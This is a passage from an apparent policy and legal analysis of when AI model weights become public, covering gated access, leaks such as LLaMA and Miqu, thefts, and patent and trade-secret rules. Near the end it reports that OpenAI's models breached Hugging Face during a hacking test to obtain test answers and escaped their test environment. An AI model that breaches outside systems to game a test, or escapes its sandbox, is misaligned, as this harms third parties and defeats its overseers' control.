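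Manual approval can be nearly as open, as Meta's Llama models show. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users of Llama 2 to fill in their details, tick a box to accept the licence and expect an approval email within one working day. Some applicants for later versions had more trouble. In a forum thread called *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user was still waiting for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, and another suggested getting an ungated copy instead, such as those uploaded by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software.

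In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, an applicant had obtained access through Meta's website but not on Hugging Face. The applicant was told that Meta's staff decide each request by hand and that anyone who looked could find other copies.

Recipients who upload copies of Llama 3 are not leaking it, because the licences allow them to redistribute the weights on conditions such as including the licence. Meta could therefore reject an applicant who then downloaded the same model lawfully from someone else. To tell whether access is restricted, a regulator would have to read the licence and search for other copies as well as look at Meta's page. The page alone would show a form, a human reviewer and a record of rejections, which are normally good evidence of a real restriction.

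### AlphaFold 3: a numbered copy for each applicant

Access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is more strictly gated. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent company. The companies described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, and researchers complained in an open letter that they could not check the results. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind released the code and offered the weights that November.

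The terms on Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form limit the weights to non-commercial use by or for organisations such as universities, research institutes, news organisations and government bodies. Applicants give their name, country, work email address and organisation, along with a website, which can be a LinkedIn page, confirming that the organisation exists. Google aims to reply within two or three business days and can refuse anyone at its sole discretion.

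Successful applicants may share the weights only within their organisation. They may publish the model's predictions, but may not use those predictions to train a similar model. Google DeepMind adds in the code's documentation that people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. A researcher who accepts a copy from a colleague at another organisation therefore has no permission to use it, even if the colleague obtained it properly.

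The file is still easy to copy. According to Boston University, approved applicants get an email with a link to download a file of about 1 gigabyte. A connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer the file in under two minutes, so it is much easier to pass on than OPT-175B.

Google's main protection is a unique identifier in each file, linked to the applicant's form. Google also keeps time-stamped records of access and downloads. If a copy appears online with its identifier intact, Google should be able to tell whose it was. This gives every holder a reason to be careful that they would not have if all copies were identical.

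The identifier points to a person more precisely at some universities than at others. Applicants state on the form whether they intend to give other researchers access, for example on a shared computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no, and the University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* instructions require every user to request and use a personal copy. If a university stores one shared copy instead, the identifier leads to whoever filled in the form, who may not be the person who leaked the copy.

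The identifier also helps only if Google sees the leaked file, so someone who passes the weights to a drug company that runs them in private may never be caught. Two holders could compare their files and perhaps find where they differ, but whether they could remove the identifier depends on how Google inserted it.

AlphaFold 3's weights are not public by most of the tests discussed so far. Google decides who receives them, recipients agree not to pass them on, and Google can enforce the agreement against a named person. The weights also fail both conditions for "published" technology in American export law. Both conclusions hold even if thousands of researchers have copies.

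Other recent terms are looser. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* let recipients distribute the model, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, under set conditions. If those conditions allow recipients to send the weights to any non-commercial researcher, such researchers can get a copy without applying to Google, and the terms mainly restrict how the weights are used.

### Managed access to biological models

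Biologists have thought harder than most AI developers about who should receive a model. Their models are usually small and open. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) observes that this makes them easier to train, share and modify. AISI tested removing dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that some developers have cited to justify open release. The filtering was effective and selective, but fine-tuning could sometimes undo its effects. Controlling who has the weights matters more when fine-tuning may undo a safeguard.

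In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a scheme for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. The scheme sorts models by how much they could help someone do harm, and sets easier conditions for hosted access than for a copy of the model.

| Risk level | Who may receive the weights | Who may use a hosted version |
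|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

The checks also become stricter at each level. At level 2, a developer confirms an email address and an affiliation. At level 3, it might call the applicant or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. At level 4, it verifies the project itself, for instance by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

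Licences are also stricter at higher levels. Recipients may pass a level 2 model only to other legitimate users, and may not pass on a level 3 or 4 model at all. For those two levels, Carter and Butchello suggest a signed licence instead of a click-through one, or a protected system that lets researchers work with the weights but not download them.

Google's checks for access to AlphaFold 3 are about as strict as those for level 2, and its ban on sharing outside the organisation is closer to level 3. Yet the framework's example of a level 1 model predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules, which is close to what AlphaFold 3 does. If AlphaFold 3 belongs at level 1, everyone would have access to it under the framework. Google probably restricts access more for the sake of Isomorphic's business than for biosecurity, so strict access rules are not evidence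 that a model is dangerous.

Restricting the weights may also achieve little if a developer releases everything needed to recreate them. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train a model that performs equally well. Much of the structural data behind AlphaFold 3 was already public. Within months of the AlphaFold 3 paper, other teams had released similar models, including Boltz-1, which anyone can download and use commercially.

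Several developers host their most capable biological models instead of sharing copies of the weights. EvolutionaryScale provides its ESM3 protein model through an API and lets academics download only a smaller version. OpenAI also hosts GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. It first opened the model to selected users, and in May 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners. Eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since September, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories.

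OpenAI has widened access several times, apparently without giving the weights to anyone new. If it admits the wrong laboratory, it can close the account. A rule that counted users would classify each expansion as a step towards publication, but a rule about weights should not.

### Copies with cloud providers

Even hosted access can require a developer to share its weights, because many developers offer their models through another company's cloud. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models from Anthropic and others, the developer delivers the model to Amazon, which copies it into an account that Amazon's staff run. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot read what customers type.

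This arrangement protects customers but leaves the developer dependent on Amazon to keep the weights secure. The contracts are private, but they presumably contain strict secrecy terms, because both companies earn money from the model only while rivals can't run it. Amazon counts as one holder of the weights, no matter how many customers use Bedrock.

Access works differently when a customer wants to run the model on its own machines. For open models, Hugging Face supplies Dell's business customers with packaged software that downloads the weights when it starts, using an access token from a user who has already passed the gate. The package does not contain the weights, so Dell can distribute it widely without distributing a gated model. But Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so the developer's list may show one employee's username while the weights are on a server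 that the whole company uses. If that employee leaves and the developer withdraws their access, the company will still have the weights.

Some suppliers of closed models use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the model encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner can't simply read it. Google has offered Gemini this way for use in customers' own data centres. The customer has the weights in its building but, if the protection works, can't copy them or pass them on. It is debatable whether such a customer is a holder, although it has a working model that Google can't reach if the machine is disconnected from the internet.

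### Copies for evaluators and governments

Outside evaluators often do not need a copy of the weights. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the organisation received access on 26 October 2026, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI provided several variants of the model, including one without any biological safeguards.

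SecureBio found that an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The report describes access to variants, not a transfer of weights, and OpenAI could swap variants during the test, which suggests that it was running the model itself. Developers have a strong reason to keep a variant without safeguards on their own servers, because a leak would be especially harmful.

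Governments sometimes receive a copy of a model's weights. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists from three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The scientists wanted to use the model for research, not just evaluate it, and the laboratories cannot send secret material to a company's servers. Few holders are better at keeping secrets, but OpenAI cannot freely inspect a machine on a classified network, so it has to trust the laboratory's controls.

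It is unclear from public information about the White House's testing framework whether officials will want an account for using the model or a copy of its weights. A copy would let them test the model without the company watching, but it would also add one more place from which somebody could steal the weights.

### Weights inside phones

A phone maker that builds a model into its phones gives a copy to every buyer. Apple and Google do this with small language models, because a model on the phone works without a connection and keeps the user's data private. The buyers do not apply for access, and most do not know they have the file.

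The maker can encrypt the weights, but the phone has to decrypt them to use them, and the owner controls the phone. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of those, 41 per cent did not protect their models at all, and the researchers extracted models from 66 per cent of the rest with fairly simple methods. These were ordinary apps from several years ago, and the protections that Apple and Google build into their own phones are probably stronger.

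Under the European patent rule, selling a product makes public whatever a buyer could learn by analysing it, so extractable weights in a phone could be public from the first sale. They might not count as public if extraction takes excessive effort, a point that the Enlarged Board left open in *G 1/23*, or if a licence that forbids extraction creates a duty of secrecy. The licence argument is weaker, because a phone maker that sells to anyone cannot reasonably expect millions of buyers to keep the weights secret when they do not know they have them.

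### How the arrangements compare

The table scores each arrangement from 0 to 2 on four features. A higher score means the arrangement is closer to a public release.

- **Eligibility:** 0 if the developer picks the recipients, 1 if it judges applications, 2 if anyone qualifies.
- **Secrecy terms:** 0 for a negotiated ban on sharing, 1 for a ban in standard terms, 2 if recipients may share the file.
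- **Copying:** 0 if recipients get no file, 1 if they get a protected one, 2 if they get an ordinary one.
- **Unknown holders:** 0 if the developer knows every authorised holder and could trace a stray copy, 1 if it only knows the authorised holders, 2 if it does not know who has the weights.

| Arrangement | Eligibility | Secrecy terms | Copying | Unknown holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, partners with copies | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
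| OPT-175B | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Automatic gate, licence allows sharing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3, manual gate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-Rosalind, hosted | 1 | No copy to share | 0 | 0 |
| Closed model with a cloud provider | 0 | Probably 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, outside evaluator | 0 | No copy to share | 0 | 0 |
| Model built into a phone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

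The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would mislead because one feature can cancel another. Meta's review of Llama applicants scores better on eligibility than an automatic gate, but the review hardly matters when anyone approved may post the file. GPT-2's partners could copy the weights as easily as a Llama user can, so only the contract and the choice of partners protected them.

AlphaFold 3 and a model whose access requests are approved automatically would both be called "gated", although they differ on three of the four features. A developer that describes its weights as gated should therefore have to state whether it rejects applicants and whether recipients may share the file. The weights are public if it rejects no applicants and allows recipients to share the file.

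### The case for giving researchers copies

One good reason for researchers to want a model's weights, rather than only API access, is that they can then be sure which system they are testing. Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B, which they had developed, with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. OPT-175B did better at detecting hate speech, but they suspected that the API might include safety controls that were not part of the original GPT-3, so they could not be sure which system they had measured.

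Weights also stay the same, so if ten universities have the same file, each can check the others' results for as long as they like. OpenAI's quick replacement of the variant that SecureBio had criticised was good for safety, but another laboratory could repeat the original test only if OpenAI kept the old variant and agreed to provide it.

Independence is harder to secure by contract. GPT-2's partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what those grounds were. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access. A board would make the choice of recipients more independent, but the developer could still control what users see when it hosts the model.

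Early access can also improve the release decision. Cornell's researchers found evidence that making GPT-2 larger brought diminishing returns in fooling human readers, and Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned the model on extremist writings to see what propaganda it would produce. OpenAI drew on its partners' research when it decided to release the largest version.

### The case for suspicion

"Researcher" is a broad category that is easy to claim. AlphaFold 3's form accepts a LinkedIn page as proof that an organisation exists, and the groups eligible for OPT included rival companies' laboratories. Developers could check more strictly, but Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, has treated this bias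 as a key challenge for its planned pandemic-preparedness platform. A developer under pressure to be fair may loosen its criteria until they exclude very few people.

Model weights are hard to keep secret at universities. Students and staff come and go, computing clusters are shared, and scientists are expected to help others reproduce their results. Many journals and funders require authors to make data and tools openly available, so a researcher may have signed one agreement that forbids sharing the weights and another that requires it. In 2023 Meta limited access to LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, but the weights leaked.

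The label can also benefit the developer. A company that gives its model to every laboratory that asks will gain users, citations and a reputation for openness, and can still tell regulators that it has not released the weights. California does not count access primarily for evaluation as deployment, which gives companies another reason to describe ordinary users as evaluators.

Research access can be useful without a copy of the weights, whatever the programme is called. Reviewers judging a new method may need only the code. Someone studying how a model answers questions can use a hosted version, provided the developer discloses any filters and keeps old versions available. Copies are most useful for work on the model's internals, such as tracing how it reaches an answer or testing whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards.

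The protected system that Carter and Butchello describe is probably the best compromise for that work when the model is dangerous. Researchers could examine and modify the weights on machines that do not let them take the file away. A developer running the system could watch their work and cut them off, so an independent host would be better. The host would need money for computing and staff, and some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees doubted that foreign scientists would readily use a host that belonged to the American government.

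## Leaked and stolen copies

After a leak, the public can often get weights the developer never meant it to have. Few of the rules discussed so far specify whether this access alone makes the weights public. LLaMA is the best test case for them because the dates are well known.

### LLaMA: a week from approval to BitTorrent

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for copies, and Meta decided each request individually, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the models on the anonymous forum 4chan.

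The four models together have about 118 billion weights, which take up 236 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading them at 100 megabits per second takes a little over five hours, so outsiders could have had everything on the first day. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, published in Computing, reports that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the ones Meta had distributed and found them identical. The second-smallest model could run on a single data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, expected hardware to be the main obstacle to using the largest model. A week after the leak, a programmer released free software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

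On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down weights that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face did so. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the model, and GitHub removed the script the next day. These notices had no effect on people already sharing the torrent.

Meta's spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers. The attempts had succeeded, so from then on people needed Meta's approval for permission to use the model but not to get the file. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought this was the worst possible outcome, because LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Spammers would run an unlicensed copy that a hospital with a legal department would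 hesitate to use.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the release so lightly that it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines.

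The senators had good reason to call the leak predictable, since Stable Diffusion had leaked the year before. Its predictability is a reason to blame Meta for the leak, but it doesn't help determine when the weights became public. If a predictable leak counted as publication before it happened, LLaMA would have been public in February, when an ordinary person still had no way to get it.

### When each test would have called LLaMA public

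Some of the rules in this table did not exist in 2023, and others did not cover models as small as LLaMA. The table gives the date each test would have produced if it had applied.

| Test | When LLaMA became public | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| European patent rule | When the first approved researcher got a copy, or on 3 March | Whether that researcher was free to share it |
| American patent test | On 3 March or within a few days | When people in the field could have found the torrent |
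| Trade-secret law | Within days of 3 March | How far the copies had spread |
| NTIA's suggested 10,000 entities | Unknown | How many organisations had a copy |
| EU Code of Practice, security duty | On 3 March, if read literally | When the public could download the weights |
| US export rules, section 734.7 | On 3 March, or never | Whether the owner has to do the posting |
| US copyright law | Never | Whether the owner authorised the distribution |

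Under the European rule, whether the early date counts depends on what the approved researchers had promised. Meta called the copies on Hugging Face unauthorised, which suggests it did not think recipients were free to share the weights with everyone. If Meta was right, the weights became public only when the torrent appeared.

The American date is uncertain by a few days because 4chan threads can disappear quickly. But a user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's official GitHub page for LLaMA. People who wanted the model would have looked there, so the proposal served as an excellent index. By 8 March, when news outlets had covered the leak, it would have been hard to argue that interested people could not find the file.

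No one could have said when the weights reached their ten-thousandth holder. Meta said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, but some of those may not have been approved, and there was no list of who had received the weights by torrent.

Two of the tests depend on the owner's decision, and Meta did not later offer the original LLaMA to everyone, releasing a successor, Llama 2, instead. Under these tests, the original model might never count as published, even though strangers were running it on laptops. That result is reasonable for copyright, which concerns the owner's rights, but strange for a rule about who can get the model.

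California's definition of deployment would have applied before the leak, when Meta sent out the first copies. Meta might have relied on the exception for evaluation, since its spokesperson said that sharing models with researchers helps the company "evaluate and improve" them. The leak itself would not have been a deployment by Meta, because someone else made the weights available.

### NovelAI, Miqu and Llama 3.1 405B

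LLaMA leaked from a large group of lawful recipients. Three other leaks began differently.

NovelAI, a company that sells access to AI-generated stories and pictures, had not shared its weights with researchers or customers. On 6 October 2022, three days after it opened an image generator to subscribers, intruders broke into its code repositories. Its source code and weights soon circulated as a torrent. No secrecy agreement could have prevented this, because the intruders were not people the company had given the weights to.

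The NovelAI leak also shows how hard it is to track copies of a leaked model. Hobbyists can merge image models by averaging their weights, and they are widely believed to have mixed NovelAI's into many popular models. A developer that searched download sites for exact copies would miss a merged model, although every weight in it may come partly from the stolen one. Whether the merged model keeps the original's special abilities depends on the proportions used, so a rule about "the weights" of a leaked model would need to address derivatives.

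In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a Mistral AI model to Hugging Face under the name "miqu-1-70b", in versions compressed to fewer bits per weight. Users found it surprisingly good, and some noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model built on Llama 2 and said the leaked version carried a watermark.

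The uploader did not name Mistral, so anyone searching for a Mistral model would not have found the file. By the reasoning for misnamed uploads, the weights became public when somebody identified them. But many people who downloaded Miqu wanted any strong model they could run and cared little about its origin. To them, the weights were accessible from the day of the upload, or at least from the day forum users began recommending them. A rule meant to track the spread of dangerous abilities should therefore count the weights as public from that earlier date.

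Mistral could have demanded that Hugging Face remove the file. Mensch instead joked on the download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and the file stayed up. Mistral had not authorised the leak, and the joke was hardly a licence, but a company that knows its weights are on a popular site and leaves them there can't easily claim later that they are confidential. If section 734.7 is read as requiring the owner to decide on publication, one could argue that Mistral published the model by leaving the file up.

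Llama 3.1 405B leaked on 22 July 2024, one day before Meta planned to release it. A copy appeared briefly on Hugging Face under the name "miqu-2", and a torrent followed. The full-precision file takes 18 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, which means many people who started at once would have finished only shortly before Meta's planned release.

The leak did little harm to Meta because the company had already decided to publish. The official download came with Meta's licence the next day, whereas LLaMA's unauthorised users never got one. If Meta had been planning to cancel the release because of a bad test result, a leak 18 hours before launch would have mattered a great deal. A developer that sends weights to cloud companies and other partners before a launch should therefore expect to lose the option of cancelling some time before the official date.

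### Thefts without a public copy

Some more recent thefts have not produced a file that anyone can download. In October 2026, hackers twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks found that the early October intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that the hackers had access to unfinished model weights. Neither report mentions anyone posting the weights.

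An incomplete model may still be useful. A copy saved halfway through training usually runs but performs worse than the final version. A file with missing parts may not run at all. If a customer was fine-tuning an open model, most of what the hackers obtained was already public, and only the customer's changes were secret.

The criminals' motive also matters. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known group that is after money. Such a group has no reason to give weights away, but it may sell them to anyone who pays. A sale to one buyer who keeps them private would leave the weights inaccessible to almost everyone. Offering them to any buyer on a criminal market would be much closer to publication, even if the price were high.

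The breach of 24 October came through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. A customer that had entrusted its weights to Fireworks might not have known this provider existed. Counting the holders of a model's weights leaves out this risk from a shared supplier.

Another intrusion in 2026 could have been much worse for model developers, because Hugging Face stores private and gated models as well as public ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and was still assessing whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

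Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had been looking for the answers to the test and took them from Hugging Face's database. Neither company said in its statement that private or gated weights were exposed, so there is no good reason to treat the models stored there as leaked. The assurance about public models does not settle the matter on its own, because it concerns tampering with files that were already public, not whether private files were read.

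The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes OpenAI's models as having escaped, meaning that they got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. Neither the newsletter nor OpenAI describes a copy of the weights leaving OpenAI's servers. Such an escape can do serious damage, but it does not by itself give anyone a new copy of the model. OpenAI could still switch off the more capable prototype involved, and it did.

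### What patent law forgives

Patent law accepts that a thief can make an invention public. It protects the inventor by ignoring the disclosure for a limited time.

Under section 102(b)(1) of the US patent statute, a disclosure during the year before the application does not count as prior art if it came from the inventor, or from someone who obtained the information "directly or indirectly" from the inventor. This covers a thief who posts the invention and a stranger who repeats the thief's post. It also covers inventors' own disclosures, so an inventor does not have to prove that anyone did wrong.

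Europe is stricter. Article 55 of the European Patent Convention excuses a disclosure only if it occurred within six months before filing and resulted from an "evident abuse" against the applicant or a display at certain official exhibitions. The EPO's Enlarged Board held in G 3/98 that the six months count back from the actual European filing, even if the inventor applied earlier in another country. If a thief posts an invention in January and the inventor applies in the United States in February and in Europe in December, the posting doesn't count against the American application, but the European one is too late for the exception.

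An accidental disclosure may not count as an abuse. In T 585/92, the Brazilian patent office had mistakenly published an application too early. An EPO board held that this was not an evident abuse, because abuse depends on the state of mind of whoever disclosed the invention. In Europe, a contractor's careless leak can therefore do an inventor more lasting damage than a theft.

Few developers would try to patent weights, but the structure of these rules is useful because it separates whether the public has the information from who should bear the loss. A thief's posting makes the invention public at once, but the inventor still has time to act. Section 734.7 of the export rules has no comparable second step for deciding who bears the loss, whether or not one reads it as covering stolen files.

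An inventor's time to apply for a patent can run out before the inventor knows about the theft. In *Evans Cooling v. General Motors* (1997), Evans said that General Motors stole his invention, an engine-cooling system, after he demonstrated it at the company's test facility in 1989. General Motors put such a system in its 1992 Corvette and took orders through independent dealers. Evans applied for a patent in July 1992, more than a year after the first orders.

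The Federal Circuit assumed that the theft had happened but still held the patent invalid, because the invention had been on sale for too long. Evans wanted an exception for stolen inventions. The court refused because the dealers and their customers had taken no part in the alleged theft, and their dealings counted even if the thief had prompted them.

This is hard on Evans, who could not have met a deadline he did not know about. The best defence of the decision is that innocent people need to be able to rely on what they can see. A dealer could not have known where the cooling system came from, just as someone who downloads a model from a well-known site may not know that a customer's employee leaked it. But the argument is weaker for a model that can build cyberattacks, because car buyers who relied on the sale did not endanger anybody. A regulator might reasonably expect even innocent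 holders to delete such a model.

### How far a trade secret can spread

A company whose weights are leaked or stolen is more likely to rely on trade-secret law than on patents. A trade secret is valuable information that others do not generally know and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. When someone posts it, a court has to decide whether so many people have learned it that it is no longer secret.

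The leading case is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, which a California appeals court decided in 2004. The association licensed the encryption that prevented people from copying films on DVD. In October 1999, DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption, appeared on the internet, and many people, including Andrew Bunner, republished it. The association sued in late December and won a preliminary injunction ordering the defendants to stop.

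The trial judge worried that if posting a secret ended its legal protection, a thief would have every reason to post it as quickly and widely as possible. The appeals court nevertheless lifted the injunction. The program had spread so widely before the association went to court that there was probably no secret left to protect, and an order against Bunner would have restricted his speech for little benefit.

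The court said a trade secret can survive being posted online if the publication is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that the people who would profit from the information do not generally learn it. An earlier decision, *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), gave posted secrets less protection. It concerned Church of Scientology documents that had been on the internet for ten days. The federal court in Virginia regarded a secret posted online as effectively part of the public domain, and thought that people who merely downloaded it were not liable, although the person who first posted it might be.

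*Bunner* is the better precedent for weights because it allows a developer to recover from a small mistake. Suppose a university student puts a partner developer's model on an open server and removes it after an hour. If logs record only one download, by a student who agrees to delete the file, competitors still do not have the model, and calling it public would serve no useful purpose.

Meta would have had a much harder case over LLaMA. It sent its first notices within three days, far faster than the DVD association went to court, but by then the torrent had spread through several AI communities. Acting quickly helps only while there are few enough copies to find. DeCSS was short enough to print on a T-shirt, whereas LLaMA's size added hours to each download. But a large file can still spread quickly over BitTorrent, because each person who downloads it can help supply the next.

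Even after the secret is lost, the owner can sue the thief for the damage, and in serious cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But a court cannot restore the secret by ordering one more person to take the file down. Copyright may give the developer another remedy, if it covers weights at all, because widespread infringement does not end a copyright.

### Classified material after a leak

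The United States government uses the opposite rule for its own secrets. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. In November 2010, WikiLeaks posted American diplomatic cables online, where anyone with a browser could open them. The White House budget office then told federal employees and contractors that the cables were still classified, and that people without authorisation should not read them on government computers.

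Keeping leaked information classified has some logic, even if it looks absurd. If a leak ended classification, an official could lawfully disclose a secret by first getting someone else to post it. An enemy can also learn more from official confirmation than from a leak. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold evidence about a CIA detention site in Poland because testimony from former CIA contractors would have confirmed what journalists and a European court had already described.

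Confirmation matters for weights too. Until Mensch confirmed it, people could only suspect that Miqu came from Mistral. A takedown notice can also confirm a leak, since a developer is unlikely to demand the removal of a fake. But anyone who runs a model can see what it can do, so a developer protects much less by staying silent than a government does.

Most commercial weights are not classified, but a fine-tuned copy could be. For example, OpenAI agreed to install a model on a classified network at Los Alamos. If scientists there fine-tuned it on secret data, the new weights would presumably be classified, and would remain so even if somebody posted them online. Government scientists might then be unable to study the model on their ordinary computers while foreign laboratories were already running it.

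The classification rule shows that lawmakers can keep information controlled after it becomes public. The control binds people who obey the law, particularly those with security clearances, and has little effect on anyone else. A similar rule for leaked weights could stop cloud companies from offering the model and reputable firms from building products on it. But it would also keep the weights from defenders who want to find out what attackers can now do.

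### One secret thief or everyone

A state that steals a model for its spies or its army has good reasons to keep the copy to itself, since posting it would give its rivals the same abilities and reveal the theft to the developer. Such a theft gives a dangerous organisation the weights but does not make them public in any ordinary sense.

The danger of theft seems real. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

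States and companies can also copy a model's abilities without taking the file. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Distillation doesn't create a new holder of the weights. The developer also has some chance of noticing it because the requests pass through its own servers, whereas someone who has stolen the weights never needs to contact the developer again.

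The rules treat the two kinds of loss differently:

| Rule | Copy posted to everyone | Copy stolen by one state and kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| American patent test | Public once people in the field could find it | Not public |
| Trade-secret law | Secret ends once the copy has spread widely | Secret survives |
| US export rules | Published, on a literal reading | Not published; the theft may be an unlicensed export |
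| EU Code, duty to secure the weights | Ends, on a literal reading | Continues |
| EU Code, incident report | Due within five days of learning of the theft | The same, if the developer ever learns of it |
| California, incident report | Only if death or injury results | The same |

The European patent rule is harder to apply when a spy secretly steals weights for a state. It makes more sense to say that the theft doesn't make the weights public, even though one could argue that the spy is a recipient who has promised no secrecy. The rule counts a free recipient as the public because that person may lawfully pass the information on, which a thief may not do.

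American patent law reached a similar result in *W. L. Gore v. Garlock* (1983). Another company had secretly used a machine to stretch Teflon tape and sold the tape before Gore applied for a patent. The Federal Circuit held that this secret use did not count against Gore's patent, because nobody could learn the process by looking at the tape. Similarly, the victims of a state's cyberattack do not gain access to the stolen model used to prepare it.

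A secret theft can be as serious as a public leak. A posted model may reach thousands of criminals, but defenders can also download it, test what it can do and prepare for it. A secret copy benefits only the thief, who may have the money and chips to run it on a scale that few private users could match. If the model was unreleased, defenders may not even know that such abilities exist.

A developer that discovers a secret theft should keep guarding its own copies of the weights, because other states and criminals still do not have them. It also has a strong reason to warn its government, whereas everyone can already see a public torrent. A rule that required a report only when weights become "publicly available" would miss the thefts that officials are least likely to learn about in any other way.

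The state might eventually give the weights to domestic companies. The *Garrett* court would have treated that as much closer to publication than sharing among government agencies. If any company in the country could get the model by asking a ministry, a large part of the interested public would have access to it, even if people abroad did not.

Someone else could also steal a model from an intelligence agency that has stolen it, and the developer has no contract with that agency and no way to inspect its security. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. The next month, the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread to more than 200,000 computers.

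## Which test should trigger which duty

A regulator could avoid these conflicting answers by borrowing one test from patent law and using it for every duty. The argument for doing so is short:

1. In patent law and in AI regulation alike, someone has to decide whether information is beyond recall.
2. Patent courts have workable factors for deciding this.
3. Those factors should therefore decide when model weights are public.

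GitHub (2024) came close to this view when it told NTIA that no single metric can measure wide availability. It suggested looking at how many developers build on a model, how much people discuss and link to it on social media, and whether popular applications include it. These indicate use more than access, but a regulator would weigh them together, much as a court weighs the patent factors.

### Whether either field is about recall

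Patent judges need to know what the public had access to on a certain date. It doesn't matter whether anyone could have withdrawn it later. If the library in Freiburg had lost its thesis on starch a week after cataloguing it, the thesis would presumably still have counted against Hall.

Thomas (2025), in *The Scope of the Prior Art*, writes that the rules on prior art are meant to keep existing knowledge free for everyone, protect businesses that have relied on it, and encourage inventors to look for old solutions before paying for new research. None of these purposes requires that the information be impossible to withdraw.

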